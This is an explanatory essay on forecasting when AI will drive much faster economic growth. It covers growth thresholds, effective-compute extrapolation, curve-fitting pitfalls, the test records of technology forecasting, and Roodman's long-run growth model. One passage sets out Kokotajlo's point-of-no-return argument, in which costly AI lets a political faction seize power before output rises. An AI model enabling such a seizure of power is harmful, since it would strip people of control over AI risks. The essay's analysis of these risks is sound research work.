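# Forecasting When AI Will Transform the Economy

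## What is the second phase, and what would count as its start?

AI products have improved quickly for years, but economic growth has hardly changed. Tom Davidson found in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that output per person in the technologically leading countries had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of a speed-up. In the second quarter of 2026, American output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent, as the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长* (2026). On the day that figure came out, Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK Invest, announced that AI models were processing 25 times as many tokens (fragments of text) as a year earlier, and said that this would probably push growth into double digits.

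Here, the first phase is the period in which AI improves steadily, mostly through human effort and rising spending, while the economy grows at about its usual rate. In the second phase, AI makes the economy grow much faster than before. Many forecasters expect this pattern, but nobody has fixed the line between the two phases. AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did is usually called "transformative AI", and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that writers who use such language are often ambiguous about what would qualify.

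Davidson's main argument for expecting a second phase is historical. For most of the last 10,000 years, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. This feedback loop broke around 1880 because richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems that substitute well for human workers and researchers could restore it, since output can buy more AI systems much as it once fed more people. Davidson concluded that growth above 30 percent a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and the feedback loop alone does not determine when such growth would begin.

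Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Davidson at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compared forecasting AI's impact to watching a pan of water heat up. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* the water has gone from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit without a bubble, and it will boil at 212. The comparison makes forecasting look a little easier than it is, because forecasters know the boiling point of water but not the corresponding figure for AI. Karnofsky acknowledges this, saying he knows of no measure of how transformative AI is that rises regularly every year and could simply be extrapolated.

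### Faster research and a faster economy

The second phase starts when AI speeds up the economy. Forecasts of rapid change often conflate this with AI speeding up AI research, which does not by itself start the second phase.

If a laboratory's models completed a year's research every month, its next models would be far better, but national output would barely move until customers bought them and reorganised their work, or until somebody built the factories that the new designs needed. The economy could also speed up without any such laboratory. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic theory, distinguishes the two routes. Machines that automate production can build more machines, which would by itself raise growth dramatically, while machines that automate research can improve themselves. The AI company Anthropic drew a similar distinction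 in its economic model, where AI raises the productivity of existing work and separately speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

Faster AI research may bring capable AI and the resulting economic change sooner, but people disagree sharply about how much sooner. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster who worked at Open Philanthropy, set out the positions in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Some people expect automated AI research to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, with physical technology hardly improving until then and afterward advancing by centuries in months or less. Others expect the loop to close only once machines also automate the physical side of AI, including chipmaking, so that change takes years and shows up earlier in the physical world. A third group thinks automated science will speed up research modestly or just maintain its old pace.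 Cotra suspects that many people in this last group expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual work) very soon and a transformed world very late.

Modellers of AI research therefore forecast milestones inside AI companies. The forecasting group AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A forecast for that milestone gives the date of an event in AI research, and an unknown length of time separates that event from the start of the second phase.

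### Growth rates and thresholds

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the growth rate make large differences in how long output takes to double. Output that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 |
| 4.5% | 16 | 155 |
| 15% | 5 | 405 |
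| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1 | 102,400 |

Each of these rates has its advocates. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), collects predictions from people in and around the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts 30 percent "and beyond", and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicts yearly doublings in the 2030s. Moll and Imas believe that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but they still think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They add that such growth would be massive, though it would not count as the second phase by most of the thresholds below.

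The oldest of those thresholds comes from Karnofsky (2016). *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added more specific tests. AI would pass one of them if, unaided and for roughly what a human would cost, it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or accounted for more than half of world wages.

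Cotra bases her definition of transformative AI on the industrial revolution, when annual growth in world output rose tenfold, from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. She thinks of transformative AI as software that causes another tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. From today's rate, that means growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, and even at 20 percent, output doubles in under four years. Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, a condition that later users of the definition tend to drop. A program could therefore qualify even if it sat unused on a company's servers and world output grew at only 3 percent a year.

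Other thresholds are based on actual growth. Davidson used "explosive growth" for anything above 30 percent a year in world output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) more carefully requires world output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. An economy that shrinks from 100 to 75 and returns to 100 the next year has grown by 33 percent but is no larger than before the disaster. A current bet on a 15 percent one-year rise in American output per person, described in EconoTimes's *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), has the same safeguard.

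The territory a forecast covers can matter as much as the growth rate it specifies. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 15 percent while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. World output then rises by 6 percent, so a forecast of 15 percent growth would be correct for that country but not for the world.

The second phase could also be defined by work or pay instead of growth. Davidson's later model of how AI progress might accelerate, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks. This is again a test of ability, and it excludes physical work. A stricter standard would be that payments for AI make up most of the world's income, which requires people to deploy AI and pay for it. But income is an unreliable guide to growth. AI's owners could collect half of world income while output barely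 changed, if AI replaced workers at nearly their old wage. And if competition drove the price of AI towards zero, AI could do most of the world's work and bring in very little income.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, clears up much of this confusion by separating three stages. A capability exists when some AI system first has it, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment comes when firms build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Transformation begins when AI has significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states. AI researchers mostly forecast the first stage and economists mostly forecast the third, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact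 until 2045" may both be correct.

A single forecaster can also give several dates for the same transformation. She might expect a laboratory to have an AI that can do an accountant's whole job in 2029, ordinary firms to use it by 2032, and the productivity statistics to show it in 2038. If three journalists asked her when AI will transform accounting, each could print a different date and quote her correctly.

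Even within the capability stage, the choice of milestone changes the forecast. In her predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance to the near-full automation of AI research, 5 percent to AI that outdoes top human experts and 2.5 percent to self-sufficient AI. Survey answers also depend heavily on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time needed for deployment accounts for some of this 69-year gap. Karnofsky took a gap of almost 80 years in an earlier survey as a sign that the respondents had not thought very hard, which seems likely to explain some of this gap too.

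### Is output the right marker?

A fourth date that might matter is when the outcome becomes settled. Open Philanthropy has suggested that by 1810 the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed, although most of it was still to come. Daniel Kokotajlo uses a similar idea in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* to object to timing AI by economic output at all.

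Kokotajlo cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth follows from AI's capabilities after a lag. The point of no return would too, but perhaps from different capabilities and after a different lag, so there is no particular reason for the two to coincide. He gives the example of an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, which would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers but cheap enough for a political faction to draw its power from. A seizure of power also may not require factories, as making new products does. Rival states might also hoard their best AI, so that it never raises economic output.

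Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly following its trend since antiquity, and it didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, and he allows that the point of no return could equally come years after growth accelerates. In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he stood by the argument and reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano was unconvinced. Christiano expects AI products to be developed so quickly that companies can deploy them and speed up the economy before substantially better versions exist.

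Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that output is concrete and easy to measure, and answers that a vague definition of the right thing beats a precise definition of the wrong one. But output is also hard to game. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and test questions leak into training data. Thresholds for computing power can give companies a reason to stay just on the side that suits them. A developer can tune a model to a test, but has no comparable way to push up the measured output of the world economy. Figures for a single small country are easier to distort, because multinational companies can move assets and profits onto its books without producing more there.

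According to an August 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, US growth figures are about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States, and the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error of that size would matter little for a threshold of 15 or 30 percent growth, but it would make 5 percent growth look like 3 percent.

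I think Kokotajlo's objection holds against using output as a warning of danger, because anyone who waits for growth to reach 15 percent before acting may have waited too long. The objection is much weaker against using output to define the second phase, since that phase is an economic event.

### Effective compute and the shapes of growth

Forecasters usually draw AI's progress as a capability curve, which plots how capable AI systems are against time or against the inputs used to build them. One common input is effective compute, the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a company uses ten times as much computation, and its algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold. Cotra converted algorithmic gains into compute this way in her 2020 forecast, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures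 Model* (2025).

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess was that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that can readily perform a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. Getting from one to the other would take four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and roughly eight if it grows about threefold a year.

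Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year, like a savings account at fixed interest, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. An economy whose annual growth rose from 2 percent to 30 percent and stayed there would still be growing exponentially, only much faster.

Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Davidson's long-run data fit this pattern. The growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. If the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years and the quantity becomes infinite. No real economy can do that, so some limit must make growth fall behind this schedule before the sixteen years are up.

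An S-curve has a built-in bend, because growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off near a ceiling. The spread of a new technology often follows this shape, since adoption can't exceed 100 percent of firms. Suppose that 1 percent of firms use some AI tool in its first year, 2 percent in the second, 4 percent in the third and 7.5 percent in the fourth. A forecaster who assumed steady doubling would expect every firm to have the tool by the eighth year. On an S-curve with the same early figures, 56 percent have it in the eighth year, 72 percent in the ninth and 84 percent in the tenth. In the fourth year the two curves differ by half a percentage point, which is less than the error in most surveys of firms.

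## Why is the date harder to forecast than the shape of the curve?

Turning a capability curve into a date takes three numbers: the level AI has reached today, the level at which the second phase would begin, and the speed of travel between them. Suppose, to keep things simple, that effective compute measures all three. It stands at E₀ today, the second phase needs E₁, and it grows at a steady continuous rate *g*, which is the natural logarithm of the factor it gains each year. After *t* years it has reached E₀ exp(*gt*). Setting this equal to E₁ and taking logarithms gives the wait:

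*t* = ln(E₁/E₀) / *g*

Tenfold growth a year makes *g* equal to 2.30, and threefold growth makes it 1.10. If the second phase needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, the wait is 3 years at tenfold growth and a little over 6 at threefold growth. If it needs 1,000,000 times as much, the wait is 6 years or almost 13. Starting from December 2026, the four waits end between late 2029 and mid-2039, although all of them assume exponential growth.

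Errors in the requirement and in the growth rate, *g*, affect the forecast date differently. If the true requirement is ten times higher than a forecaster thought, the wait grows by a fixed amount, ln(10)/*g*, which is one year at tenfold annual growth and just over two at threefold. At tenfold growth, even a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by only three years. An error in *g* stretches or shrinks the whole wait, so it moves the date more when the threshold is further away.

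Estimates of *g* vary a good deal. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. For algorithms, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree on gains of roughly three to four times a year. Multiplying five by three gives growth of 15 times a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gets its higher figure by tracking the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. Using 60 instead of three would give growth of 300 times a year, though the figure may not belong in this formula at all, because matching a level that others have reached may be easier than reaching a new one.

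| Growth in effective compute a year | Wait for 1,000 times today's level | Wait for 1,000,000 times today's level |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 15-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 300-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

A change of this sort has already moved one published forecast. Davidson's model of accelerating AI progress originally had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raised this to about 12-fold, which by the formula above would cut the wait for any given increase in compute to 37 percent of its former length. With one further change, the model's mean date for full automation of the economy was 2030, with 2026 in the aggressive scenario and 2035 in the conservative one.

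The effective compute needed to start the second phase is harder to estimate than the growth rate, because nobody has seen a second phase begin. It is the unknown boiling point in Karnofsky's comparison with heating water. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), effective compute could reach about 1,000 times its current level by the end of the decade if the recent pace meets no major obstacle. The second phase would begin then if it needs a thousandfold increase, but a millionfold increase would take twice as long at the same pace.

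Forecasters could learn something about the requirement by plotting capability against compute for past models, but very few models have public data on both. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. None of the 35 open-weight systems in the sample (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had a METR time horizon. Because 73 percent of the quantitative measurements came from one METR programme, an error in its tasks or methods could affect most of the data.

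The measurements have changed too, because METR revised its tests. Costa compared the old and new results for seven systems that had both, and a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. A forecaster who switched scales would therefore see growth about a fifth faster and expect to wait about a sixth less time to cover the same remaining distance, even though no AI system had changed. With so few systems, growth on the new scale could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent faster.

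### One shape, many dates

If you removed the years from the bottom of a capability chart, you would lose only the date. The curve would have the same shape whether it covered five years or fifty.

Growth that is faster than exponential makes this especially awkward. Let *x* be the level of AI capability, starting at 1, and let it grow according to

d*x*/d*t* = *k* *x*^(1+*e*)

Here *k* is the growth rate at the start, and *e* fixes how strongly progress feeds on itself, since the growth rate at any later moment is *k* times *x*^*e*. With *e* = 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time *x* quadruples. With *e* = 0 it never changes, and the curve is an ordinary exponential. For any positive *e*, the solution is

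*x* = (1 − *ekt*)^(−1/*e*)

which becomes infinite when *t* = 1/(*ek*). A real quantity would run into some limit first, but the blow-up date still shows roughly when the dramatic part would come. The solution contains *k* and *t* only as a product. Halving *k* therefore doubles the wait for every point on the curve and leaves its shape, which depends on *e*, exactly as it was.

With *e* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2 a year, the curve blows up at ten years. After two years, it is within 5 percent of an ordinary exponential with the same starting rate. After nine years, it has reached 100, while the exponential has reached about 6. The table adds a curve with *e* = 0.25.

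| Time from the start | *e* = 0 (exponential) | *e* = 0.25 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 2 years | 1.49 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 9 years | 6.0 | 10.9 | 100 |
| Blow-up | never | 20 years | 10 years |

So at the end of the second year, a forecaster who could measure capability to within 5 percent could not tell whether the blow-up was eight years away, eighteen years away or never coming. Real measurements of AI capability are much less precise than that. *From AGI to ASI* describes the two forces that would set *e* in practice: AI contributes more and more to research, while each further advance takes more effort and money. The difference between these forces is hard to measure reliably early on, and it may change.

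In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind, with *e* close to 1, to nearly 2,000 years of world population estimates. They announced that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) explains that the exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The equation was serious, though, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. When the date arrived, the world had a little over 8 billion people, many of them worried about falling birth rates.

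Von Foerster's calculation had an error range of five and a half years either way. Ranges like this cover mistakes in fitting the curve but not the possibility that the curve will stop applying. The population biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children, as they later did.

Later work on the same data shows how much the date can change while the shape of the curve stays the same. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) found that population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 followed a curve that reaches infinity in the year 3130. Around 1693, growth switched to a curve with the same formula but different constants, which reaches infinity in 2030. A demographer in 1690 with perfect records and the right formula would have predicted a date 1,100 years too late, because she could not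 have known that the speed of growth was about to quadruple. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

Three more centuries of data don't make it easier to choose among curves. Yakovenko recounts that Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, using figures up to 2000, tried blow-up years of 2030, 2040 and 2050. They had to raise the remaining time to powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively (1/*e* in the notation above). Given the scatter in the data, Yakovenko considers these powers too close to distinguish, even though the dates span twenty years.

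### Where will an S-curve level off?

A forecaster who expects AI progress to level off has a similar problem estimating the ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), where *x* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When *x* has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90 percent of *r*. That drop of one tenth is the only sign of the ceiling, and it is hard to detect because the growth rate also varies from year to year. The curve keeps getting steeper until *x* reaches half the ceiling, just as it would if there were no ceiling.

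Consider two S-curves that both start at 1 and at first roughly double every year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After three years they stand at 7.5 and 7.9, after six at 39 and 60, and after ten at 91 and 506. In the third year, the curves differ by only 6 percent despite the tenfold difference in their ceilings, and a forecaster could remove most of that gap by slightly adjusting the growth rate *r*. Early data mainly determine a combination of the ceiling and the date of the midpoint. With yearly doubling, raising the ceiling twofold and moving the midpoint one year later gives almost the same early numbers.

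Epidemiologists faced this problem in the spring of 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, including the effect of lockdown, to Spanish data up to 29 March, when the curve had already begun to bend. The model fitted the past well, but active cases peaked in only 26 percent of the futures compatible with the data and kept growing, more slowly, in the rest. Active cases did peak, around 18 April. The bend could not be used to tell the two outcomes apart, because a lockdown too weak to stop an epidemic also bends its curve for a while before exponential growth resumes at a lower rate.

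Castro and colleagues then tested whether bad data explained the uncertainty by generating artificial data from their own model, with no gaps or errors. Fitting the growth phase alone still produced a wide range of possible futures, and adding more days of data did not always narrow it. The warning about bends also applies to the S-curves that forecasters fit to AI test results, although the mathematics of an epidemic under lockdown is a little different from that of a technology approaching its limits. A slowdown may mean that progress is nearing a ceiling, or that it is changing from one rate of growth to another.

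### What the calendar adds

People can understand the science behind a technology without knowing when it will be built. Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (from If Anyone Builds It) notes that he could not have said the first one would be ready to test in six years. In the formulas above, *g* and *k* were constants, but in practice they depend on how much companies spend, how long construction takes and what governments allow. All of these can change while the relation between compute and capability stays the same.

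Spending affects the date most directly. Epoch AI reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. That accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the fivefold yearly growth of training compute, so the remaining factor of 3.4 has to come mostly from larger budgets and longer training runs. If budgets and training times stopped growing while algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. A millionfold increase would then take nine years instead of five, so the spending decisions of a few boards of directors could move the date by four years even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

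Large investments also tend to come in steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will pay for one expansion, release products and see what they earn before paying for the next. Each round takes longer than the one before. A company can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands of them in about half a year, but it needs one to two years for a new data centre, two to three for a very large power plant, and four to five for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Builders can work on several data centres at once, but they can't fill them until the chips have been made.

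Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold expansion adds about a year to these delays, which would push a trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The guess is rough. Epoch AI said the true effect might be half as large, and Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more usual.

Governments can move the date in either direction. American environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, while a state-backed crash programme could cut construction times. Governments may also change policy in response to the forecast. On 30 March 2020, a day after the last figures in the Spanish fit, Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks. Castro and colleagues think this may have played an important role in producing the peak, which had looked unlikely from the earlier data.

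Shocks such as a war, a financial crisis or a lucky discovery also make the date harder to forecast, especially if their effects don't fade. If AI progress falls below its trend in a bad year but catches up over the next few years, the dates of later milestones don't change. If progress resumes from the lower level without catching up, every later milestone is delayed, and the next bad year adds to the delay. Records of older technologies give some idea of which pattern is more common.

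### Tests on other technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, covering 10 to 39 years each. They fitted six different rules to the data available up to a given year, used each rule to forecast costs in later years, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. They repeated this for every technology and every possible starting year. One rule is a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Another is Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

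Wright's law did best, with the plain trend over time close behind. Under every rule, errors grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues estimated that the square root of the logarithmic error rose in a straight line, by about 2.5 percent a year. For example, using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

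Those errors in cost look worse when converted into errors in the date on which solar power reaches a given cost. The forecast cost falls by a factor of three per decade, so an error of a factor of two, which is typical for 2020, amounts to about 6 years of progress. An error of a factor of five, as for 2030, amounts to nearly 15 years.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered 66 cost records and kept the 53 technologies that were clearly improving. Their model takes the logarithm of last year's cost, subtracts an average improvement, and adds a random shock. Each year starts from the previous year's cost, so the effects of shocks never fade. They estimated the average improvement from only the five most recent yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

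If the model is right, the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* yearly changes, should grow in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

The *τ* term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from estimating the average yearly improvement from a short and noisy record, which adds the same error for every year of the forecast. With *m* = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead, 10 for five years, 30 for ten and 100 for twenty. The square roots of these values imply that the error in a twenty-year forecast should be about nine times as large as in a one-year forecast. Beyond five years, the error in the estimated trend adds more to the total than all the later shocks combined.

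The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, which suggests that shocks to technological progress tend to last. The squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond could match the size of the errors by including these runs in the model.

They also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic, so AI's speed may not make its date easier to forecast. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by about 10 percent a year has yearly shocks equal to about one year of progress. For a technology whose cost falls by about 40 percent a year, the shocks are roughly four times as large, but each year's progress is five times as large, so a typical shock still equals 0.8 of a year's progress. Combined with the error formula, this implies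 that a forecaster with five years of data who predicts a milestone ten years away should expect to miss it by something like six or seven years, whether the technology is fast or slow. This conversion from costs to dates is rough, and some technologies were steadier than the line, such as transistors, which improved very fast with shocks equal to only half a year of progress.

The tests make extrapolation look a little more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond selected the improving technologies using their complete records, which nobody had at the time. This excluded nuclear electricity, for instance, whose cost mostly rose. Even among the technologies they kept, progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast. All of these forecasts are also of prices in dollars, whereas a forecaster of the second phase has to estimate the threshold as well.

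### When is a trend over time good enough?

Still, these results are fairly good evidence for simply extending the line. The forecasts used no information about why any technology was improving. Farmer and Lafond saw several clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless, and accuracy kept improving as they lengthened the record from 4 years to 16. Experts who knew the details have sometimes done worse. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

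Karnofsky likewise considers extending a long-running trend one of the better ways to forecast. In January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and it didn't feel like a global emergency, but some people extrapolated the growth in cases and foresaw overflowing hospitals. This is compatible with what happened in Spain two months later, because people could use the trend to foresee an emergency well before it was obvious and still be unable to date the peak.

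Trends over time often work because something underlying them is growing steadily. Nagy and colleagues noticed that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all their technologies. If production doubles every three years, then "costs fall by a fifth with each doubling of production" and "costs fall by a fifth every three years" are the same forecast, and we can't tell from past data which rule is correct. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount. The forecasts would differ only if production grew faster or slower than before. If a factory owner halved the growth of output, for example, costs would fall more slowly if they depended on production, but at the same rate if they depended only on time.

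AI capabilities have so far risen alongside spending on compute, so the same confusion is possible here. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that compute drives time horizons, so that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they moved the arrival of AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay was seven years, because more of the required progress would happen during the slowdown. The original and delayed forecasts fit the data up to 2025 about equally well.

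It is reasonable to trust a steady trend for a year or two ahead unless there is news that its inputs are changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a trend in AI capability by three years, but cautions that this ignores whatever drives the trend and that the pace may already have changed. The case for trusting a trend over ten years is much weaker. For the second phase, Whitfill and colleagues also had to assume that AI would not start to speed up its own development through better software alone. If it does, capability will rise faster than the old trend before it reaches the threshold, and a forecaster who extended that trend correctly will have predicted too late a date.

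## What do trends in economic growth and AI revenue imply?

The second phase is an economic event, so the most direct way to forecast when it will happen is to extrapolate an economic trend. Forecasters have tried this with world output, using rough estimates that go back more than 12,000 years, and with AI companies' revenue, which has been growing several-fold a year but has only a few years of data. Extrapolating world output gives a date around the 2040s and extrapolating AI revenue gives about 2031, but assumptions that are hard to rule out can move either date by a decade or more.

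### One curve through 12,000 years

While working at Open Philanthropy, David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019:

d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ* √(*Y* · *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

Here *Y* is world output. The term *sY*^(1+*B*) is output that people reinvest in producing more. This is the self-reinforcing growth from the previous section, with *B* in place of *e*. The term *δY* covers steady losses, such as worn-out tools and forgotten knowledge. The last term adds randomness. In it, d*W* is one tiny step of a random walk, and *σ* sets the size of the shocks. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may overstate or understate how random economic history has been. His preferred estimate of *B*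 is 0.55, so each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

A random shock to the size of the economy also affects its later growth, so the effects of early shocks compound. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the same work, shows twenty simulated histories that all start from the estimated output of 10,000 BCE. Output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE in one, perhaps because the wheel was invented a thousand years early, and is still finite in 5000 CE in others. Simulations that start from the output of 2019 agree much more closely. Output becomes infinite in nearly all of them by the end of the century, and the median date is 2047. Roodman gives that median a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, which covers errors in fitting the equation but not the random shocks that make simulated histories differ, or the possibility that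 the equation is wrong.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output, since innovations take time to spread and energy is limited. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another growth explosion.

Transformative AI arrives some years before 2047 on this path. By Cotra's definition, world output would more than double within four years of its arrival. One forecaster measured Roodman's chart with a ruler and roughly estimated that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which puts transformative AI at about 2037. On the smooth curve that Roodman drew through the same data, the first four-year doubling begins in 2034 or 2035. The forecaster also used the spread of simulated futures to estimate a chance of about 20 percent that transformative AI arrives by 2030, but advised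 against relying on any of these numbers because the model uses no evidence about AI.

Roodman also fitted the equation to other data, with quite different results.

| Data | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2047 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
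| Preferred, with uncertain early figures scaled down | 2050 |
| Preferred, with uncertain early figures scaled up | 2043 |
| Preferred, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative output series, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

The ancient data are poor. The first figure is a guess of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. To fill gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person moved with population. His figures therefore show income per person falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think European incomes rose after the plague. But the median moved by only three or four years when he cut the oldest figures by almost two-thirds or raised them 2.7-fold, with smaller changes to later ones.

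Recent data matter far more. With figures up to 2000, the method gives 2031. Adding data up to 2019 pushes the date back by sixteen years, so it receded almost as fast as time passed. This happened because growth did not speed up. The smooth curve has world output growing by more than 6 percent a year in 2019 and about 9 percent by the end of 2026, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4 percent a year.

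### Steady growth and sudden eras

Rich countries are an even bigger problem for the curve. American output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while the curve implies a growth rate that keeps rising. British figures fit a little better. Output per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose fivefold in the twentieth, so its growth rate about doubled, whereas the curve implies something closer to a quadrupling.

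Roodman replies that accelerating growth is easier to explain than steady growth. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. He thinks the past two centuries could be a temporary departure from the longer pattern. But when he fitted his model only to the data before each date and simulated forward, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, the high and low misses would have come in no particular order.

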